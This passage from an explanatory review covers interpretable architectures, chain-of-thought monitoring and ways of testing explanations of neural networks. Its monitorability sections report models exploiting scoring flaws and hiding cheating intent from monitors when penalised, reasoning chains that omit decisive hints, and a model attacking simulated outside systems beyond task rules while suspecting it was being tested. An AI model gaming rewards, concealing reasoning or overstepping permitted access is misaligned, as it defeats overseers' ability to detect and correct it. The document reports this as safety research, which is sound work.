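| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet, both designed for readability, scored below the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts can't specialise independently because they share parts. The comparison doesn't settle which design is best for language, because Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X themselves and the scores count only neurons that track the board. But it shows that a design can look readable on one measure and do badly on another. Sparse activations alone don't explain MoE-X's lead, since zeroing negative values in the ordinary model lowered both of its scores.

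On ordinary text, the small version of MoE-X had a *perplexity* of 19.4. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. An ordinary mixture of the same size scored 18.4. GPT-2 small scored 22.8, but it uses 124 million parameters per token, while the mixtures use 180 million. The medium version of MoE-X did slightly better than the ordinary mixture, at 14.8 against 15.4. So making a mixture more readable seems to do little harm to its predictions.

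Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already have some of this benefit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well researchers could detect a concept from a model's neurons. In mixtures, the best single neuron was often nearly as good as a larger group, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. So many concepts in mixtures have their own neuron, though that neuron might still have other jobs on text outside the test. Goodfire's researchers found the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B easy to describe, and because that model is also a mixture of experts, part of their result may depend on its architecture.

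### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

*Gradient routing* lets researchers decide before training which parts of a network will learn a subject, whereas in Monet they have to find out afterwards which experts learned it. Normally, every training example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes multiplying the updates from each example by a mask, which is usually 1 for the parts of the network that the example may change and 0 for the rest.

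A developer could let passages about dangerous viruses change only one block of neurons, then delete that block after training. This restriction applies only to learning, so the rest of the network still takes part in every prediction. The developer would know where the knowledge was supposed to be, but not how the block represented it. Unlabelled passages could also teach the same facts to the rest of the network.

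### Layers that only multiply

The non-linear function in an ordinary neuron makes it hard to work out from the weights how a layer combines its inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a layer without one. A *bilinear* layer computes two weighted sums for each neuron and multiplies them:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Every output is therefore a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and a table Q can list exactly how much each pair contributes. A standard technique called eigendecomposition rewrites the table as a sum of squares:

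xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)²

Each v_i is a pattern in the input, and λ_i is the strength and sign of its effect. Researchers can calculate both from the weights without running the network on any data, even if they can't understand the individual neurons.

Suppose an output should be active only when a word is a negation (n = 1) and the text so far suggests that something bad is coming (s = 1). The product ns does this. It can be written as a weighted sum of squares, (n + s)²/4 − (n − s)²/4, and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network can multiply using the same identity. The two squares cancel if only s is 1, and the result is 1 if both are.

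Pearce and colleagues found a circuit like this in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. When the current token is "not" and earlier parts of the model favour a word like "bad", the circuit makes words like "good" more likely instead. Two patterns dominated the circuit, with λ values of 0.62 and −0.66. Their combined output had a 0.66 correlation with the feature's real activation, so they explain much of its behaviour but not all. The team says it picked this example because it was clear.

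The method also worked well on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the leading patterns detected the top horizontal stroke in different positions. Keeping only a few patterns for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The researchers also found from the weights that some networks relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without first running a network, they used those pixels to design masks that made it misread digits.

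Bilinear layers perform almost as well as standard modern layers. Pearce and colleagues got the same loss for the same training time, and a slightly worse loss for the same amount of data. However, someone has to choose which output direction to analyse. In the last layer, it can be the score for a token or digit. In the middle of a deep model, the team took directions from sparse autoencoders, which need data to train and add errors of their own. The patterns must also be at right angles to one another, unlike features in superposition.

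Depth is another problem. If one bilinear layer feeds into another, the result contains products of four of the original inputs. With 512 inputs, there are about 131,000 different products of two, but nearly three billion products of four. A person can study the patterns in one layer, but an exact table for several layers together quickly becomes too large to study.

### Adding up the senses of words

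Backpack models avoid this problem at the output by making the last step a simple sum. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every token in the vocabulary 16 fixed *sense vectors*. To predict the next token, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the token at position j, and α_ℓij is its non-negative weight at position i. The unembedding then turns o_i into scores. Because the weighted sum and the unembedding are both linear, a sense always contributes the same list of scores, multiplied by its weight. For the word "science", one sense raises the score of "fiction", another that of "replication" and another that of "settled", so these senses aren't the ones in a dictionary.

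Sense 10 of "nurse" encodes a gender stereotype. Before weighting, it adds 11.62 to the score of "She" and subtracts 11.39 from the score of "he". Sense 10 of "developer" lowers the score of "She" by 15.27.

Take the text "when the nurse walked into the room," and suppose that lower-case "she" also gets 11.62, that the model gives this sense a weight of 0.1, and that all the other senses together add 3.0 to "she" and 3.2 to "he". The score for "she" is then 3.0 + 0.1 × 11.62 = 4.16, and the score for "he" is 3.2 − 0.1 × 11.39 = 2.06. If these are the only two options, turning the sense down has this effect:

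| How much of sense 10 remains | Score for "she" | Score for "he" | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.16 | 2.06 | 89% |
| Half | 3.58 | 2.63 | 72% |
| None | 3.00 | 3.20 | 45% |

The sense vector doesn't depend on context, so one edit applies to every sentence containing "nurse". But the size of its effect varies with the weight. At a weight of 0.02, the sense would change the gap between the two scores by 0.46 instead of 2.30.

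Hewitt and colleagues tested this on sentences about various professions. They divided the probability of the more likely pronoun by that of the other, so an unbiased model would score 1. Removing sense 10 reduced the Backpack's average score from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best amount to remove for each profession reduced it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the profession word's embedding only reduced the average from 7.02 to 6.72. The researchers don't know why the Backpack was less biased to begin with. They also edited the senses of "MacBook" to replace Apple with HP. The model then wrote about MacBooks as HP products, but the paper shows only a few samples.

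Unlike the purely additive model of film reviews, a Backpack can in principle handle "not bad", because the weight on a sense of "bad" can change when "not" comes before it. An ordinary transformer calculates these weights, and in the largest Backpack it had 124 million of the model's 170 million parameters. That Backpack's perplexity was 20.1, compared with 20.2 for a transformer the size of its weighting network, but the Backpack took about 1.4 times as long to run and did worse on a test of grammar.

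The weights themselves are also unexplained. A user can see that sense 10 of "nurse" made "she" more likely, but not why the network gave that sense a weight of 0.1. With enough different sense vectors, a complex weighting network could even combine them as arbitrary building blocks, regardless of what each one seems to mean on its own. The researchers say in their paper that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is.

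### Replacing attention with prototypes

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, redesigned the part that moves information between tokens. Each layer has 32 *prototypes*, which are learned vectors, and each prototype P_k controls one channel. The layer works as follows:

1. It compares every earlier token with every prototype and divides the token's information among the channels. Channel k gets the share w_jk = softmax_k(x_j · P_k / τ), where τ controls how evenly the layer divides it.
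2. Each channel stores a weighted average of what it has received, M_k = Σ β_k^(i−j) w_jk V x_j / Σ β_k^(i−j) w_jk, where both sums cover the tokens before position i. The number β_k, between 0 and 1, makes older information fade. At 0.9 its influence halves about every 7 tokens, and at 0.99 about every 69.
3. The current token reads from the channels in shares that depend on a second comparison with the prototypes.

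Because a channel stores only an average, unrelated information in the same channel would blur together, so training should lead each channel to store related information. The prototypes found include ones for women, New Zealand and COVID. Resetting the "women" prototype lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, and by 3.1% on average, with almost no effect on perplexity.

The evidence that each prototype has a single job is weaker. The researchers showed the language model GPT-5.1 the ten passages that most strongly activated each prototype and asked how many unrelated themes they contained. The average was 3.9. Sparse autoencoder features from a comparable transformer averaged 4.3 or 4.7, depending on how the team selected them, and a baseline meant to have no real themes averaged 7.0. Prototypes therefore had somewhat fewer themes than sparse autoencoder features, but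 a typical one still had several. Yordanov and colleagues warn that the labels are approximations.

In the larger of two test settings, the Prototype Transformer had a worse perplexity than a standard transformer (29.5 against 25.8), though a judge model slightly preferred the Prototype Transformer's writing. It also had trouble with long texts. When the researchers doubled the context of a small version from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while the standard transformer's fell from 62.7 to 61.9. Widening the model largely fixed this. The design's computation grows more slowly with text length than attention's, so its speed advantage is greatest on long texts, where a fixed number of channels is also most restrictive.

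*Codebook Features* (2023) keeps attention but limits the output of an attention head or MLP block to a few entries from a learned list called a codebook. If every head and block has a codebook, a researcher can write down everything these components have added to the residual stream as a list of entries. But ordinary weights still determine which entries the next layer selects, and the list doesn't explain why it selects them.

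### Readable parts, unreadable combinations

All these designs make certain parts of the model easier to describe, but the model's behaviour also depends on how those parts affect one another, and ordinary dense computation usually determines that. The Prototype Transformer, for instance, keeps standard MLP layers, so someone who knew exactly what the "women" channel contained would still not know what the next MLP layer did with it.

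More parts can also make the whole network harder to follow. One Monet layer has about 34 billion possible pairs of experts, and the next layer has just as many. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that even if all of GPT-3's millions of neurons were labeled, the labels would still need to be organized or summarized in some way. Weight sparsity deals with this problem more directly by removing most of the connections, but it takes much more compute.

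Most of the evidence also comes from small models. The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters, MoE-X used at most 555 million per token, and the bilinear language models had up to 16 layers. Elhage and colleagues tested SoLU in a model of 50 billion parameters, but most of the gain in readability had disappeared at that size. Ordinary mixtures of experts are more promising because companies already build them at large scale to save compute. If their neurons stay as easy to interpret in the largest models, researchers will get readable parts without extra compute, but will still have to work out how dozens of layers of experts produce an answer together.

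## Can a system do its thinking in words that people can read?

Another approach leaves the network opaque and has it work problems out in text, called the *chain of thought*, before answering. Companies such as OpenAI train models to produce this text by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kind of text that led to good results more likely. A chain can run to thousands of tokens, and people can read it without a sparse autoencoder or a list of concepts.

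How much people learn from a chain of thought depends on how much of the model's reasoning is in it. The network chooses every word of the chain by passing vectors through its layers, so some of the reasoning always happens outside the text.

### Why hard problems spill into the text

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text. An attention head in layer 40 can use what the first 39 layers computed at earlier positions, but nothing from the layers above. Only the token the model has just generated gets from the top of the network back to the bottom, as part of the next input. So if a calculation needs more steps in a row than the network has layers, some intermediate result has to pass through a written token.

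Suppose the task is to square a 100-digit number, divide by another 100-digit number, keep the remainder, and repeat the process on each new remainder, for 1,000 rounds in all. Nobody knows a general shortcut that works without factoring the divisor. Even if a network with 96 layers could do a whole round in each layer, it would have to write down at least ten intermediate results. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, and a 100-digit number takes about 332, so each result would need at least 22 tokens.

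Many tasks that look just as long do have shortcuts, because a transformer layer works on every position at once. For example, each box in a row might contain a slip with the number of the next box to open. Following the slips one by one, it takes 1,024 steps to find the box 1,024 moves ahead. But if the number on every slip is replaced at the same time with the number in the box it points to, each slip then gives the box two moves ahead. Another round gives four moves, then eight, and ten rounds give 1,024. A transformer could in principle do this within its layers and write only the answer.

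William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) analyzes how writing intermediate steps changes which problems a transformer can solve. Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve some fairly simple step-by-step problems without these steps once the input is long enough. If it can write enough of them, it can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time.

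The theory sets a minimum for what a model must write. The model can leave out any computation that fits within its layers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, then described a method it hadn't used. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the written steps describe everything that influenced the answer.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to measure how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. Models answer questions with no chain of thought, and the paper estimates the difficulty at which each model gets half of them right. One measure of difficulty is how long a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper, though for some questions this is only an estimate by Claude Opus 4.7. The other is the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, used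 to solve the question in any of eight attempts. The second measure is more useful here because it shows how much writing one model needed for something another can do without any.

### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Companies adopted long chains of thought mainly because they improve results, and readability was a side benefit. Conjecture, a London start-up, wanted to make readable reasoning a design requirement. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

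An ordinary chess network takes in a position and puts out a move. The kind of system Conjecture had in mind might use one part to list some plausible moves, another to work out the opponent's replies, and a third to choose a move because it protects the king. Conjecture didn't require the parts to imitate the brain. Each could be a neural network or conventional code, as long as it did its job and nothing else went on unnoticed.

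Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. It accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It compared this to Rust, a programming language that normally prevents certain memory errors. Programmers can turn off this protection only in sections they mark as "unsafe", so they know where to look when something goes wrong.

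The main purpose was to limit what a system could do. If developers understood the parts well enough, they could keep the whole at roughly human ability and would know before it went beyond that. As a test, Conjecture suggested that these systems should be able to replace the people in any plan without drastically changing how the plan works out.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published five months later, is a little more concrete. Developers would train language models for narrow, predictable tasks and use them sparingly, alongside ordinary software. They would combine the models and software into a library of reusable procedures that users could read and edit, and a person would stay involved throughout.

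Building a system from separate parts that pass each other only text could fix a weakness of ordinary chain of thought. A model that has written out its reasoning still has access to the original question when it answers, so its answer may not depend on what it wrote. In the divided system, a later part couldn't use anything that wasn't in the text it received. But readers still wouldn't know why a part wrote what it did.

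Conjecture withheld most technical details because it didn't want to help companies racing to build more powerful AI. This left critics with little to assess, and one thought the proposal read more like a wish than a research agenda. Another objected that dividing a system into parts doesn't automatically make it readable or safe, and that someone would have to show that a particular design had these properties. Critics also doubted that human-like systems would be very safe, since people often aren't. A thousand fast copies of a human-level system, they added, might together do things no person could.

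One problem with the chess example is that strong players often see a good move at a glance and can't fully explain how they found it. A system that played well for the same reasons would need some equivalent of this intuition, and Conjecture itself counted unexplained human intuition as Magic.

The most practical objection was that the plan resembled the hand-built AI of earlier decades, which learned systems had overtaken. Conjecture admitted that its route was slower. It compared the choice to one between AlphaZero, a chess system that learned by playing against itself, and Deep Blue, which took a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker.

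That comparison has held up well. Conjecture reported no tests of a working system in either 2023 publication. In December 2024 it published a roadmap that recast the idea as "cognitive software", in which people would write out reasoning processes much as programmers write code. Meanwhile, the leading companies kept training large general networks, the approach Conjecture wanted to avoid. The working systems most similar to its proposal are probably the short programs that language models write to predict people's choices, but those programs can't hold a conversation.

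### Planting a cause

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought reflects the real cause of an answer by planting a cause and checking whether it appears in the chain. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or the answer itself in the question's metadata. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought showed that it had used the hint.

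Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the researchers had to correct for chance. Suppose 40 out of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and four switch to the two options that were neither hinted nor chosen before, or two per option. Then about two of the 40 would probably have switched anyway, and the hint caused the other 38.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. Claude's chains that left out the hint averaged about 2,060 tokens, compared with about 1,440 for those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. Further training on getting answers right raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

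Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring that let them earn a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six sets of tasks, they mentioned the flaw in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that a chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer. They are weaker evidence about long or difficult reasoning, because a model can use a hint like "the professor thinks it's A" without working anything out. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test with hints that took some calculation to use. The chains of thought nearly always showed the model using the hint, which fits the argument from limited depth.

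Researchers can also edit the chain, which is a form of ablation. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains off partway or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model's final answer changed. On some tasks the answer often changed, but on others it stayed the same almost regardless of what the chain contained. So the same model can depend on its written reasoning for one question and not for another, and the text may look equally convincing in both cases.

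### Useful but fragile

In July 2025, more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading models' reasoning is a valuable but imperfect safety measure. A model has to write down some of its reasoning when a task is hard enough, and it often does so on other tasks out of habits it learned from human text. A monitor that reads this reasoning will miss some things but may catch a bad plan before the model acts on it.

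OpenAI had published good evidence for this a few months earlier. Bowen Baker and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by getting tests to pass without solving the problem. A second model that read the first model's chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

The same experiments showed that training can easily spoil this. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for chains that revealed an intention to cheat, it cheated a little less at first. With more training it went back to cheating often, but its chains no longer revealed the intention. The penalty depended on what the text contained, so training could reduce the penalty by changing the text without changing the behaviour. The joint paper therefore warned developers against training directly on the chain's content.

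It also warned about less direct pressures. If training rewards only correct answers, nothing keeps the written reasoning in ordinary language, and it may drift into shorthand that people can't follow. Developers also have a reason to shorten the reasoning, since each token takes computing time.

Changes in architecture could have a larger effect. In 2024 a team at Meta trained a model that could skip choosing a word and feed its final vector back in as the next input. A vector of 12,288 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for almost 200,000 bits, while a token carries about 16. More importantly, a model like this could do a long calculation without putting the steps into words. People who wanted to follow the calculation would have to go back to interpreting activations with tools like the J-lens.

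*Recurrent depth*, also called looping, is a milder change. Sify's article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explains that a looped model passes its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If a network with 96 layers ran 40 of them four times, it could do up to 216 steps in a row instead of 96. In the squaring example, it could then write four intermediate results instead of ten. Longer calculations would still have to pass through words, but less often.

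The joint paper recommended that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI did publish such measurements when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

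In the tests, Astra does a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of question:

- Did a planted change, such as a hint, affect the answer? This is close to the test Chen and colleagues used.
- Which steps did the model take? These tasks have only a few possible solutions, for example a maths problem that requires a particular theorem.
- Does the work have a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task?

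The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. If the two shares are multiplied, a monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| The chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, but closer when chains are long |
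| Answers and actions | Higher |
| Everything | Generally lower |

OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains. Astra more often writes little or nothing before it answers, and what it does write often lacks the evidence a monitor needs. In three sets of tasks, the gap largely closed when Astra's chains were as long as Sol's. In practice, though, Astra writes less at the same effort setting, and with both models at medium effort, it scored lower on almost every set.

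Chain length is only part of the explanation. Some of the health questions included a patient's opinion, which changed the answers Astra tended to give. Even in its longer chains, Astra often presented the answer as if it had reached it independently. Chen and colleagues found the same fault in much older models. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, which is part of the reason for its higher score on answers and actions. Some of the other gains in that row came from quirks in the tests.

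The more fundamental change is that Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models even when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. These included tasks that required an immediate number, which left it nowhere else to write its working. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch the reasoning off completely. Still, the best argument for reading chains of thought is now weaker, because fewer tasks are too hard to do without writing.

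It isn't clear why this happened. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra, and that safety experts were alarmed. According to Sify, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks the connection with hidden reasoning is much weaker than some headlines suggested. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the chains of thought. It is also quite confident that the new architecture doesn't explain another change, Astra's greater control over what its chain of thought contains. But recurrent depth should mainly affect how much a model can do without writing, which OpenAI's statement about architecture doesn't cover.

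### What the text still reveals

Investigators still learned things from Astra's chains of thought that they couldn't have learned from its actions. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks that were very hard to solve within the rules. Astra attacked outside systems (all simulated) in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a group of attempts chosen because such behaviour was more likely, Astra considered what the task allowed in every chain of thought and often went ahead anyway, so it hadn't simply overlooked the question.

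Astra also often wrote in its chains that the whole situation might be simulated. The institute couldn't tell how much this affected what Astra did. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the results would be much less worrying, but models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulated.

OpenAI released Astra despite the drop in monitorability because the model appeared to behave better in tests. In a simulation based on 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had written down such a suspicion. Astra still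 had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

That check is reassuring only if a model that suspects a test usually writes this down. Astra writes less than Sol, so the check is less reliable for Astra than for an earlier model. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that the model voiced suspicions of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The safety case for releasing a less monitorable model therefore rests partly on tests that work only if its reasoning is readable.

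If later models show another decline this large, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident that its current monitoring could catch many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. It is also exploring alternatives, including monitoring activations.

Anthropic (2025) stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. This removes the most direct pressure on the text, but a more capable model may still need less text. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Anthropic's interpretability team gave this as one reason for changing its priorities in December 2026.

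## How can anyone check that a readable explanation is true?

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still leave out a hint in the prompt that decided the answer. Circuits, features and concept labels can mislead people in the same way. Researchers have several tests for detecting false explanations, but the weaker tests miss many of them.

### Removing parts

The simplest tests remove parts of a model (ablation) to check whether the parts an explanation names are sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested necessity by deleting two small pieces of a language model's weights that seemed to help it close angle brackets. The intact model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.55. Deleting one piece reduced this to 0.16, deleting the other reduced it to 0.24, and deleting both reduced it to 0.05.

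A false explanation can pass a sufficiency test if the parts it ignores cancel out. Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive when its score is above zero. One part adds 2 for the word "great", another adds 3 if the review mentions the director, and another subtracts 3 if it mentions the cast. A researcher studies only reviews that contain "great" and mention both the director and the cast, and concludes that the score depends only on "great".

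| Parts removed | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | Positive |
| Director and cast | 2 | Positive |
| Director only | 2 − 3 = −1 | Negative |
| Cast only | 2 + 3 = 5 | Positive |

Removing both ignored parts at once changes nothing, so the explanation passes the test. But the explanation gives the wrong prediction for a review that says "great" and mentions only the cast, which the model scores at −1. Removing the ignored parts one at a time would have exposed the mistake. A real network has far too many combinations of parts to try them all.

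*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* introduces formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of six published circuits, those built into a model by hand fitted the criteria well, while those researchers had found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

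### What to put in a deleted part's place

Later layers need some number as input, so a researcher who removes a part has to put something in its place. There are three common choices:

- *Zero ablation* sets the part's activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* uses the part's average activation over some set of inputs.
- *Resampling ablation* uses the activation the part had on another input, chosen at random.

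Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a part's activation. If a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 6, a zero is unlike anything the later layers received in training, and the damage may come from the strange value instead of the missing information. An average can also be a value that never occurs, as when a neuron is always either −1 or 1. A resampled activation is always one the part really produces, but it no longer depends on the current input. Redwood Research's 2022 *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling because people who say that a part "doesn't matter" usually mean that it carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it.

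Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much the choice matters for the GPT-2 circuit that finishes the sentence about Mary and John at the store. The usual score is the percentage of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that the circuit keeps. At 100% the circuit matches the model's preference, and below zero it ranks "John" higher.

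The original researchers had used averages and reported a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole components, which matches the original description of the circuit more closely, the typical score was well over 100%. Resampling lowered the scores, as did replacing activations at every word instead of only at the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero. The circuit also matched the model much better on average than on individual sentences, where a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

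There may be no single right way to remove a connection when testing an explanation. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that software had compiled from a known program. The model reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the model, but resampling it has no effect because the value swapped in from another input is identical. An earlier benchmark had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so three automatic methods scored lower for leaving it out. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the correct circuit, and tested connections throughout, all three methods found it perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

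### Causal scrubbing

Most ablation tests examine only which parts an explanation includes. *Causal scrubbing* also tests what the explanation says those parts represent. Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test goes like this:

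1. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4). If A represents only that fact, the swap shouldn't matter.
2. Do the same for B, using a different input whose second number is above 3.
3. Replace C's activation with one from any input at all.
4. Compute D from these mixed activations, and measure how well the network still performs over many such swaps.

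In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output and simultaneously makes every swap the explanation allows. A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so it is easier to refute.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its explanation was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. On a scale where 100% is the normal model's performance and 0% is its performance when its answers are shuffled, two versions of the explanation that each added detail about one of these checks scored 88% and 84%. A version with both sets of detail scored 72%.

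A popular account of *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, did worse on the test. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the latest word is "Mary", an induction head makes "Smith" more likely. The simplest account, in which the head matches only the latest token, scored 35%. Redwood's team raised the score to 86% by revising the account so that the head could compare three tokens at a time and use more information from the first layer.

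False explanations can still pass a resampling test. If every review in the test set mentions both the director and the cast, the two parts of the network that detect these mentions always have the same activations, so resampling them changes nothing, even one at a time. The test also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. And an explanation can score too well by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, since scrambling those parts may improve the network's performance.

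Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later wrote that it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in Shlegeris's view, they are bad. The results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris now thinks that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy scale, and that researchers should judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. A commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on wrap-round addition had held up well under causal scrubbing, which fits the view that explanations start to fail as models get larger. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI settled for mean ablation on their sparse circuits and argued that it loses little.

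### Looking for the worst combination

Researchers can instead remove random amounts of the supposedly irrelevant parts, as stochastic parameter decomposition does. In the film example, this means multiplying the director and cast parts by separate random numbers r and s between 0 and 1, which gives a score of 2 + 3r − 3s. The prediction changes only when s exceeds r by more than two thirds, which happens in 1 of 18 random draws. Ten draws would all miss the change more than half the time. An adversary that searches for the most damaging values would choose r = 0 and s = 1.

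Bushnaq and colleagues built such an adversary into the training of the stochastic weight decomposition method's successor. They used the new method to split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which around 205 matter at any one token. The adversary repeatedly adjusts how much of each unimportant piece to remove, moving in the direction that most changes the model's predictions.

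| Steps the adversary took | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. A persistent adversary can make the decomposed model much worse than a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Random removals did far less harm, raising the loss from 2.71 to 2.84.

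Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why they want more than a joint removal test. For each passage in the training data, someone could invent a separate component that produces the right output for that passage and declare all the others irrelevant to it. These components would pass the test perfectly, although they would amount to a lookup table and have nothing to do with how the network works. Requiring that the output stay the same whichever mixture of the irrelevant components is removed rules this out. It also means that an explanation of one prompt should remain true when researchers combine it with explanations of others.

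Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because every network with overlapping features has some random interference, and a strong enough adversary can add it up until even a correct explanation fails. Bushnaq and colleagues limit the adversary by making it use the same pattern of removals for a whole batch of text, so it can't tailor the interference to each passage. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest that in practice a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model.

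### Predicting something new

The most convincing test is to use the explanation to predict what the intact model will do on inputs that weren't used to develop the explanation. OpenAI's bracket circuit passed such a test by predicting mistakes on long lists, but many of the circuits in Drori's replication failed one. This kind of test would also reveal the cancelling parts in the film example if someone tried a review that mentions only the cast.

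As with the two adders, the most useful inputs are those on which rival explanations disagree, so someone has to think of the rivals first. Many explanations are also too incomplete to test this way. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph alone, because the graph shows how strongly one part influenced another but not the rule connecting them.

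A researcher can also test an explanation by using it to predict what an edit to the model will do. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece of their model that was active at the start of emoticons, and rewrote its output by hand so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. This worked, with some side effects. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples was better at producing the surprised faces and at leaving other text alone. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did better than the hand edit on text near the emoticons but disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour more. The team had picked an easy case, so the result shows that the explanation was good enough to act on, but not that understanding a model is yet the best way to change it.

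### Good scores from untrained networks

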